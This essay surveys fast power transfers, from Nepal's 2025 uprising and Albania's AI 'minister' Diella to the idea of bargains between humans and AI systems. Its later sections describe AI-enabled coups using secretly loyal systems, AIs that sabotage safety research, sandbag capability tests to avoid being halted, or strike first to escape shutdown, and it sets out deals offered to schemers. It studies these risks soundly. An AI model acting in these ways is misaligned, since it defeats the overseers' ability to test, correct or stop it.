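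*Five days, five questions* (Dahal and Neupane, 2026) uses official records and more than 25 interviews to reconstruct what followed. Security chiefs expected about 8,000 peaceful protesters and made no specific plan. When the crowd broke through a barricade and moved towards parliament, officials asked for soldiers, who took more than two hours to travel less than two kilometres. The police killed at least 19 protesters that day. The cabinet met in the evening but made no substantive decision about the deaths. The next morning the curfew order came out three and a half hours late, when crowds were already on the streets. Rioters burned state buildings and attacked politicians, and Oli resigned that afternoon. An official inquiry counted 76 dead and 2,522 wounded over the two days, according to *Nepal panel recommends prosecuting ousted PM Oli for 'negligence'* (The Telegraph India).

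Oli's quick decision to ban the apps set off the violence, and slow decisions then made it worse. He might not have imposed the ban if he had needed anyone else's consent.

The bargaining over a new government started only after the killing. On 10 September representatives of the protest groups began meeting at army headquarters. Two days later President Ram Chandra Paudel appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister. He then dissolved parliament on her recommendation and called an election for 5 March 2026.

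### Who chose Sushila Karki?

The Discord poll in which Nepalis are popularly said to have chosen Karki was small. *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (Prakash, 2026) repeats the popular account. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Tech Policy Press) reports that 7,586 of the server's 154,300 members voted, and that half of them chose Karki. This was about one vote for every 1,700 young Nepalis, and some of the server's members lived abroad. The Nation (2025) doubted that poor rural Nepalis were as well represented as urban students, and asked who had the authority to ban accounts.

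The order of events also counts against the popular version. Om Prakash Aryal, who became Karki's home minister, told Dahal and Neupane that he had proposed her at army headquarters. The protest groups then formalized the choice with the Discord vote. President Paudel still had to persuade the established parties to accept her. They first wanted a sitting member of parliament as prime minister, then suggested making a young protester a member and appointing that person, Setopati reported. Paudel and the army chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, together told Oli that Karki would lead the government, according to Setopati's political sources. A retired general told DW that Sigdel had held his rounds of talks on the president's instructions. Sigdel also suggested consulting the former king, who refused to come without a written invitation from the main parties.

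The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* gives the online process more credit. In this account, Discord produced a consensus candidate whom the army and the president accepted as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, told the Indian news site BOOM that this kind of story is a "dangerous oversimplification". He thinks it more likely that a core group of organisers backed a candidate strategically.

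The vote probably mattered in a limited way. A crowd can't negotiate without representatives, and the army had been asking the protest groups to identify themselves and name some. The poll let a movement without leaders settle on one name. But if the army and the president had objected to that name, 7,586 votes would probably not have changed their minds.

The protesters' largest gain, the dissolution of parliament, came from the threat of more unrest and had little to do with the poll. Paudel wanted to keep parliament, and on 11 September Oli accepted that even Karki could lead a government as long as parliament stayed. The next morning, security officials told Paudel that the protesters opposed keeping it and that the situation had deteriorated too far, and he gave way.

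### What the haste left unsettled

Nepal's constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from government office. Paudel appointed Karki anyway under Article 61, which sets out the president's general duties, according to International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025). Opponents filed ten petitions with the Supreme Court in October 2025, according to Sakshi Post's *Nepal*. Lawyers defended the appointment as a necessity, but one of them, Bipin Adhikari, warned that setting the constitution aside in each crisis becomes a habit. In 2013 Nepal had put a serving chief justice in charge of an interim government. The Supreme Court left a challenge to that appointment pending until 2016, then ruled that it no longer mattered, which was too late to stop a government that lasted a year.

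The interim government held the election on time, which is the best evidence that the quick bargain worked. *A New Generation Takes Power in Nepal* (Mulmi, 2026) reports that the Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats. Its candidate for prime minister was Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, who had turned down the interim post. He took office on 27 March.

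By the next morning Shah's government had authorised the arrest of Oli and his former home minister over the killings of 8 September, using "urgent" warrants that no court had issued. The official inquiry had recommended prosecuting both men but had not identified who was responsible for the riots of 9 September, when protesters broke the leader of Shah's party out of prison. Shah's government promised a separate commission on those riots.

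Others may escape trial. In July a panel found that missing forensic evidence left no basis for charging senior security officials (The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026)). A proposed ordinance would let a commission settle lesser protest offences through mediation, compensation or pardon (The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z ordinance before President may pardon protesters* (2026)).

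South Africa's old rulers had months to bargain for amnesty, whereas nothing in the published accounts suggests that Oli obtained any protection before he resigned. The families of the dead have a strong claim to a trial, and Oli would have had trouble defending an amnesty. But the next Nepali prime minister to face protesters will know what happened to Oli after he resigned, and may stay in office longer as a result.

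### Albania's minister without powers

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped Albanians use a government website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). The idea is appealing because software doesn't benefit from bribes or have relatives to favour.

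BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* pointed out that Albanian ministers must be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment was symbolic from the start. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul it. The Court refused on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026)), mainly on the technical ground that the decrees contained no general rules for it to review.

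In its reasoning, published a month later, the Court treated Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality and no seat in the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The judges held that an AI system cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official to whom the law gives a power stays responsible for its use. They also required human oversight and a way to suspend a system that someone might have tampered with. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the decrees, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

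There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a single tender. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told investigative reporters that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications (ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026)). DW reports that Diella technically remains a chatbot. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), a government page, gives autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, although Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) gave a start date of autumn 2026. In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the whole process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

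Meanwhile, prosecutors charged the head of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself in the alleged scheme. Still, the case shows why it matters who controls the software. Automating tender decisions, as Rama originally planned, would shift power from the officials who sign contracts to whoever writes, trains and operates the system. Verfassungsblog (2026) criticised the government for moving quickly, with unclear safeguards and little involvement of the opposition or independent institutions, the groups most likely to notice if an operator cheated.

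### What slow institutions are good for

If a deal needs an institution's consent, that institution can delay it until one side no longer wants to sign. Once the deal is signed, the same institution can stop one side from breaking it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the classic case for this second effect in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of England before and after the revolution of 1688.

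The Stuart kings needed loans, especially for wars, but their own power created a commitment problem because no lender could force a king to repay. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than a million pounds of debt. After the revolution the Crown could not tax without Parliament, Parliament supervised spending, and from 1701 the law protected judges from dismissal at the king's pleasure. A king who wanted to default now needed the help of people who had lent him money or whose friends had.

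North and Weingast found their evidence in the public debt. The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s, around 8% at the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. A government that borrows far more would normally have to pay higher interest, so lenders seem to have come to trust this one.

The main difficulty is timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mostly with wars, so the new constitution cannot have reassured lenders at once. David Stasavage, a political scientist, found that costs were also lower when the Whigs, who were closer to the government's creditors, were in charge. A veto player protects a promise only if it wants the promise kept. The huge increase in lending is harder to dismiss, but new taxes that Parliament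 set aside to pay the interest may have contributed as much to it as the limits on the king did.

These slow institutions came out of a fast transfer of power. William of Orange landed with an army in November 1688, and Parliament offered him and his wife Mary the crown the following February. There was little fighting in England, though thousands died in Ireland when the deposed king tried to regain the throne.

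To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each body that must consent has an 80% chance of approving a good deal while it is still on offer, and a 20% chance each year of agreeing to break it afterwards. If the offer is open only briefly, the chance of approval in time falls to 30%.

| Bodies that must consent | Agreed in time | If agreed, lasts ten years | Agreed and lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
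| One, long window | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Three, long window | 51% | 92% | 47% |
| One, short window | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| Three, short window | 3% | 92% | 2% |
| One to enter and three to leave, short window | 30% | 92% | 28% |

Three veto players are much better than one when there is plenty of time. Neither arrangement is any good when time is short, but a deal that is easy to enter and hard to leave does far better. The Iranian agreement used this idea for UN sanctions, which would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The calculation overstates the advantage if the three bodies are not independent. One party can control all of them, as the Whigs' critics would have pointed out. This kind of rule also makes a rash deal, or one signed under threat, just as hard to undo.

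### Coups that need hardly anyone

Soldiers and officials also have an informal veto, because they can refuse to carry out orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check.

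AI could let a handful of people stage a coup that would once have needed thousands of willing helpers. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to themselves, then sell those systems to everyone else, including the army. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

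A takeover of this kind might be over in days and kill almost nobody, because resistance would be hopeless. In a count like Geddes and colleagues', it would appear as a coerced ending with no deaths. It would not be a negotiated transfer, because the losers would have nothing to bargain with and would get whatever the winners chose to give them.

The winners would also have little reason to be generous later. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites extend the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have also depended on ordinary people as workers and soldiers, and that capable AI and robots could end both kinds of dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho gives an earlier example of weapons shifting power between classes: Japan's skilled samurai were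 no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, though armies still needed many peasants to carry those rifles. He calls his scenario a tail risk and does not predict it.

The argument depends on machines that no government has. AI agents can already do a large share of office and software work, but no army could hold a capital city today without human soldiers. AI could also be a better check on coups than people are, because a system trained to refuse illegal orders would have no family or pension to put at risk. But copies of one system tend to behave alike, so an army of them might obey or refuse as a whole. Human armies split, and coups often fail when some units stay loyal to the government.

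Davidson and his co-authors propose several safeguards. Developers and governments should adopt rules that AI systems must obey the law and never help with a coup, whoever asks. Independent experts should inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. Companies should monitor how their own staff use the strongest models, and give several institutions access to those models. Armies should buy from more than one supplier, so that no single system controls enough force to take over.

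Most of these measures rightly aim to restore the need for other people's cooperation, but it is less clear how well they would work. Nobody has a reliable test for hidden loyalties, and a president could use an emergency to demand exceptions to the rules. Buying from several suppliers looks the most robust, because it would still help if one system turned out to be compromised.

### The danger of adopting AI too slowly

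This caution takes time, and some researchers worry more about governments falling behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a small example of delay from the pandemic, when American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least fifteen days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove obstacles to their own use of AI before they urgently need it.

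Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) adds that a government far behind the private sector in adopting AI could neither respond to dangers from AI nor oversee the companies building it. It might then buy AI in a panic during a crisis. That could also raise the risk of a coup, because a panicking government is unlikely to spend months checking the AI for hidden loyalties.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because some delays don't protect anyone's veto. Governments can shorten a fifteen-day notice period with little harm, but dropping the requirement for a legislature's consent changes how far others can trust their promises. Governments could let AI read the evidence, draft the terms and check compliance, and leave the power to consent with the people who hold it now, much as the Albanian court requires.

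A veto player can also act very quickly without AI. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some members climbed over the fence to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to cancel it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the members had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that carried out orders immediately could have cleared the chamber before the vote.

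## Bargains between humans and AI systems

Davidson and his co-authors fear coups carried out with AI systems that obey somebody. Other researchers worry about systems that pursue aims of their own, which would make AI the rising side and humanity the declining one. By an "aim" they mean that a system reliably acts as if it were pursuing something, whether or not it is conscious. No AI system can yet threaten humanity in the way they describe, so their work is mostly theoretical, with very few experiments.

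### Why humans and AIs might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can plan strategically, and have different goals from people. He expects a deal between humanity and such systems to be harder to reach than one between two countries.

Humans and AI systems would both struggle to judge who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war before, scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into odds of victory, and weapons that kill people may not damage software. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI can never be more than an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

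The growing power of AI systems is a second obstacle. They improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they increasingly help to build their successors. A deal made today might therefore seem, a few years later, to have strongly favored humans. Two obvious subjects for negotiation, an off switch and the right to self-improvement, would also shift power, the first by weakening the AI system at once and the second by strengthening it. Finland faced the same difficulty in 1939, when Stalin wanted islands whose loss would have weakened it.

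If fighting began, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a border because each expected the other to do the same, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems some territory for this reason. He also recommends measuring their abilities better, capping how much they improve, and letting them take part in democratic politics.

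His argument applies only to AI systems in a middle range of ability. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have practically no need to bargain. The argument also assumes that AI systems could act together. Copies of one system might do so easily, but systems from rival companies could have as little in common with each other as they have with people.

### Trade as a reason for peace

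Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may retrain or delete it, and has a commercial reason to do so if the system's aims are even slightly wrong. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this gives a capable system a strong reason to strike first.

They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. Shutting an AI down or retraining it can count as an attack by humans. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects to be deleted.

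A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. It would make AIs better off and their owners worse off, so owners would be tempted to withdraw it. It would also work only if the total to be divided were large enough. An AI that people exploit but do not delete must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to rebel. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to divide, but not when there is 3,999.

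Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. They have in mind ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A contract that only promised peace would be worthless, since no court would survive an attack to enforce it. If each ordinary trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. Each side then does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to keep trading, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack.

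This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the sides are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.06% less to them than the one before, the total never passes 5,000, however many trades they make. Trade therefore has to be frequent, or valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

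The example also keeps the reward for attacking fixed. An AI that was growing stronger could trade peacefully until it was sure of winning and then attack, helped by the property it had earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade would remain the better choice until the AI was so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing, or had so few limits on its time and energy that human work was no use to it. They would also make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous. But they accept that trade offers no protection from the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

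### What a peaceful deal guarantees

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also wants AIs to have legal freedoms, so that they can pursue their aims openly and have less reason to deceive people. He expects a capable AI to prefer compromise because war is wasteful even for a side that is sure to win. He is not certain of this, and has estimated that if AI transforms the world this century, there is about a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction.

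The main reply is that a peaceful compromise can still be terrible for the weaker side. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war that would destroy 1% of all resources. It would give humans at most 1% to avoid that war, and humans who expected to lose everything would accept much less. Housing everyone as densely as people live in Bangladesh would take about 5% of the world's land, not counting land for growing food. A tiny share of a vastly richer economy might be plenty, as Barnett suggests, but people would first have to survive until the economy became that rich.

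Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds this reply into a mathematical model. "Mutualism" is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The model distinguishes the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before AI existed, from the disagreement point, which is how well off they would be if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees humans only the disagreement point, which will be lower than the baseline if an AI can harm them or outbid them for land and energy.

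In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had everything, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans reach the same welfare when 5x = 1. They then need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

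Whether an AI would leave humans a fifth of the resources depends on its independence, θ, which is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human labour and infrastructure. θ is 0 if the AI could do nothing alone and 1 if it did not need people. Without a deal, the AI could at best have all the resources but only θ of its full productivity. With a deal, it is fully productive but has only 1 − x of the resources, where x is the human share. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Since humans need x to be at least 0.2, both sides can gain from a deal only if θ is below 0.8.

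| AI's independence | Most it would leave to humans | Human welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |

The limit is lower if sustaining human workers and their infrastructure takes more than a fifth of the resources. If it takes 30%, the AI gets no useful help by giving humans less than that, and trade can benefit both sides only while independence is below 0.7.

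These are the best terms humans could get, and a tough bargainer would offer less. If a breakdown in talks would cost humans half their earlier welfare, they would accept any share above about 7.6%. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer little more than that, unless it had to offer more to keep them working. Humans could therefore end up much worse off than before, even though the AI needed them.

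The 0.8 limit depends on how much the AI needs people, not on how capable it is. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from a deal, but it could also produce ten times as much alone.

This exposes a gap in Salib and Goldstein's argument from comparative advantage. They point out that even an AI better than people at every task could gain by leaving some work to humans, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. That shows human work would be worth something, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Mohseni compares human workers to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

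Humans could also keep a share of resources by threatening damage. To get a fifth from a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects this to get harder as AI output grows. The AI would be better off without humans, so such a standoff would not be mutualism.

Once people have no leverage over an AI, they depend on it caring about them. The more the AI could achieve with extra resources, the more it would have to care about people to leave them enough. If it always wants more resources, its alignment must approach perfection as its capability grows. Near-perfect alignment may not be necessary if the AI's wants are limited, or if AI also keeps making resources more productive in human hands.

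Competition between AIs could erode even good alignment, because systems that leave resources to people have less to grow with than systems that keep everything. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. The penalty must then take at least 40% of the resources of each system caught, or misaligned systems will spread.

### Stopping before it is too late

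People can refuse to let AI become more powerful while it still depends on them. Mohseni's commitment result shows why they might refuse even if going ahead could benefit both sides. As an invented example, suppose the present deal gives each side 10. A more capable AI would produce enough to give humans 20 and itself 80, but by then it would be strong enough to leave humans with 5. Humans who foresee this will halt development and keep their 10, and the AI will miss out on its 80.

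The more independent an AI would become, and the harder it could bargain, the more reason humans have to halt its development. The same problem leads declining states to start preventive wars, but halting development is less drastic than war.

If the AI could make a binding promise in advance to leave humans 20, both sides would prefer to go ahead. But the AI might later outwit whoever enforced the promise, and the same difficulty arises with the AI enforcers proposed for treaties between states. Mohseni argues that people should build the means of enforcement while they can still halt development, because any later promise would reflect the AI's greater strength.

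A policy of halting any system that proved too capable would also give every highly capable system that wanted to continue, even a well-aligned one, a reason to do badly on tests. In the model, if such systems are fairly rare and hiding their abilities has little downside for them, all of them do it. People then cannot tell from tests when to halt, and a system caught hiding its abilities is not necessarily misaligned. Goldstein's call for better measurement is sensible, but the systems might work against it.

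The commitment result also assumes humanity is a single decision-maker, although American and Chinese developers would each worry that the other might carry on. Elsewhere, Mohseni allows for different groups and finds that whoever controls something the AI cannot get from anyone else has leverage. Workers who all offer the same skills would undercut one another, but a small group that owned the chip factories could stay well off long after most people had fallen below the pre-AI baseline.

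Mohseni's pessimism depends on four assumptions that the model does not prove. These are that, as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder, lose less from a conflict and be able to do people more harm. AI seems likely to need people less, since it already does much office and software work. But people still build and run the chip factories and power stations it needs, and new kinds of human work may keep appearing. The assumption about harm is less certain, because an AI that wanted nothing people own could leave them alone, and they would then lose nothing if talks failed. Mohseni accepts this objection, but thinks an AI with unlimited wants would also want people's land and energy.

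### Paying AI systems to reveal their aims

Some researchers want to start bargaining much sooner, with AI systems that are still too weak to take over. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) consider a system that secretly has the wrong aims and sabotages safety research when it can. It has almost no chance of taking power, and it expects its developer to replace it with stronger systems that may not share its aims, so it has some reason to help people against its successors.

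They give an example of what both sides could gain. If the early system keeps sabotaging, humans have a 50% chance of staying in control, the early system has a 1% chance of taking over, and later systems have a 49% chance. If it cooperates, humans have a 90% chance of staying in control and later systems have a 10% chance of taking over. Cooperating removes only the early system's 1% chance and raises humans' chance by 40 percentage points.

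Under one proposal, humans would pay an AI system for showing how it is misaligned, reporting security holes or stopping its sabotage. Since an AI cannot own property, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees look after the system's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the system had kept the deal. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* similarly suggests that AIs promise good behaviour for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and be paid later if they kept the promise.

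Stastny and his co-authors think the main obstacle is getting the AI to believe that humans will keep their promises. Suppose an AI system cares only about its expected share of future resources, and humans promise it 2% if they stay in control. If there is a 90% chance that they do, cooperating is worth 1.8% to the system, which is better than its 1% chance of taking everything. But if it thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.9%, and it will refuse unless they offer more than 2.2%. If it thinks they are only 10% likely to keep it, they would have to offer more than 11%. Humans would still gain from that deal, but very large offers are hard to believe.

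An AI system has good reasons to doubt an offer from humans. Researchers often test AI systems by putting them in invented situations without telling them. *Being honest with AIs* points out that a system offered money for evidence of its own misalignment might suspect that the offer was such a test. Developers can also train false beliefs into a system. And even if the money is real, the law would not stop people from taking it back.

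*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about trust, and favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, in which the AI provides evidence that people can check at once and people make a payment they cannot reverse. This works much less well for the most valuable promise, that the AI will not try to take over, because nobody can check it in advance. A single AI company also lacks the authority to promise a share of humanity's future.

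Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes another idea, in which developers would attach a special "honest" label to genuine offers, never use it in a test, and compensate AIs they had deceived for safety tests. Developers would give up fairly little by using the label, but they would lose many of their most informative tests if they stopped deceiving AI systems altogether.

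The same article reports one of the few experiments with such bargains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. This suggests that giving a system an honest way to object can change its behaviour, but it is weak evidence that payment can. The experiment is also limited because Claude 3 Opus was objecting to particular tasks, which is much less risky than admitting to a plan to seize power.

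Payment could even encourage bad behaviour. A system that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it had schemed would have a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Salib also doubts that confessing would be a good bargain for the AI, because its developer would probably retrain it or refuse to release it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, suggests training AIs to dislike risk so that it is easier to pay them not to rebel. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and would likewise prefer a modest but likely payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. Developers would need to teach the system this attitude to risk even though they had failed to teach it the right aims. That is possible, but they would have to test whether the attitude held when the system had a real chance of gaining power.

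### Losing influence without a bargain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could also lose power without any AI rebelling or asking for terms. As Mohseni summarises it, governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. If AI does that work, these institutions can carry on without people and have less reason to serve them. Mohseni compares them to states that depend little on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them.

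Each step could be voluntary, as when a company replaces some of its staff, a ministry automates its decisions, or voters accept cheaper services. Carvalho makes a similar argument about elites who no longer need workers or soldiers, but here nobody has to want the result. The result is hard to prevent by negotiation because there is no opponent to make a deal with and no obvious moment to refuse.

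People would still have votes and property, which do not depend on being useful at work. Retired people keep their pensions partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire too. The economist Robin Hanson hopes humans could similarly live on income from what they own, as long as everyone, including the AIs, accepts the law. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce that law, and if AI systems do it, people will again be relying on those systems' aims.

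Because the change would be gradual, people would need to measure it to know when to act. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable the systems are.
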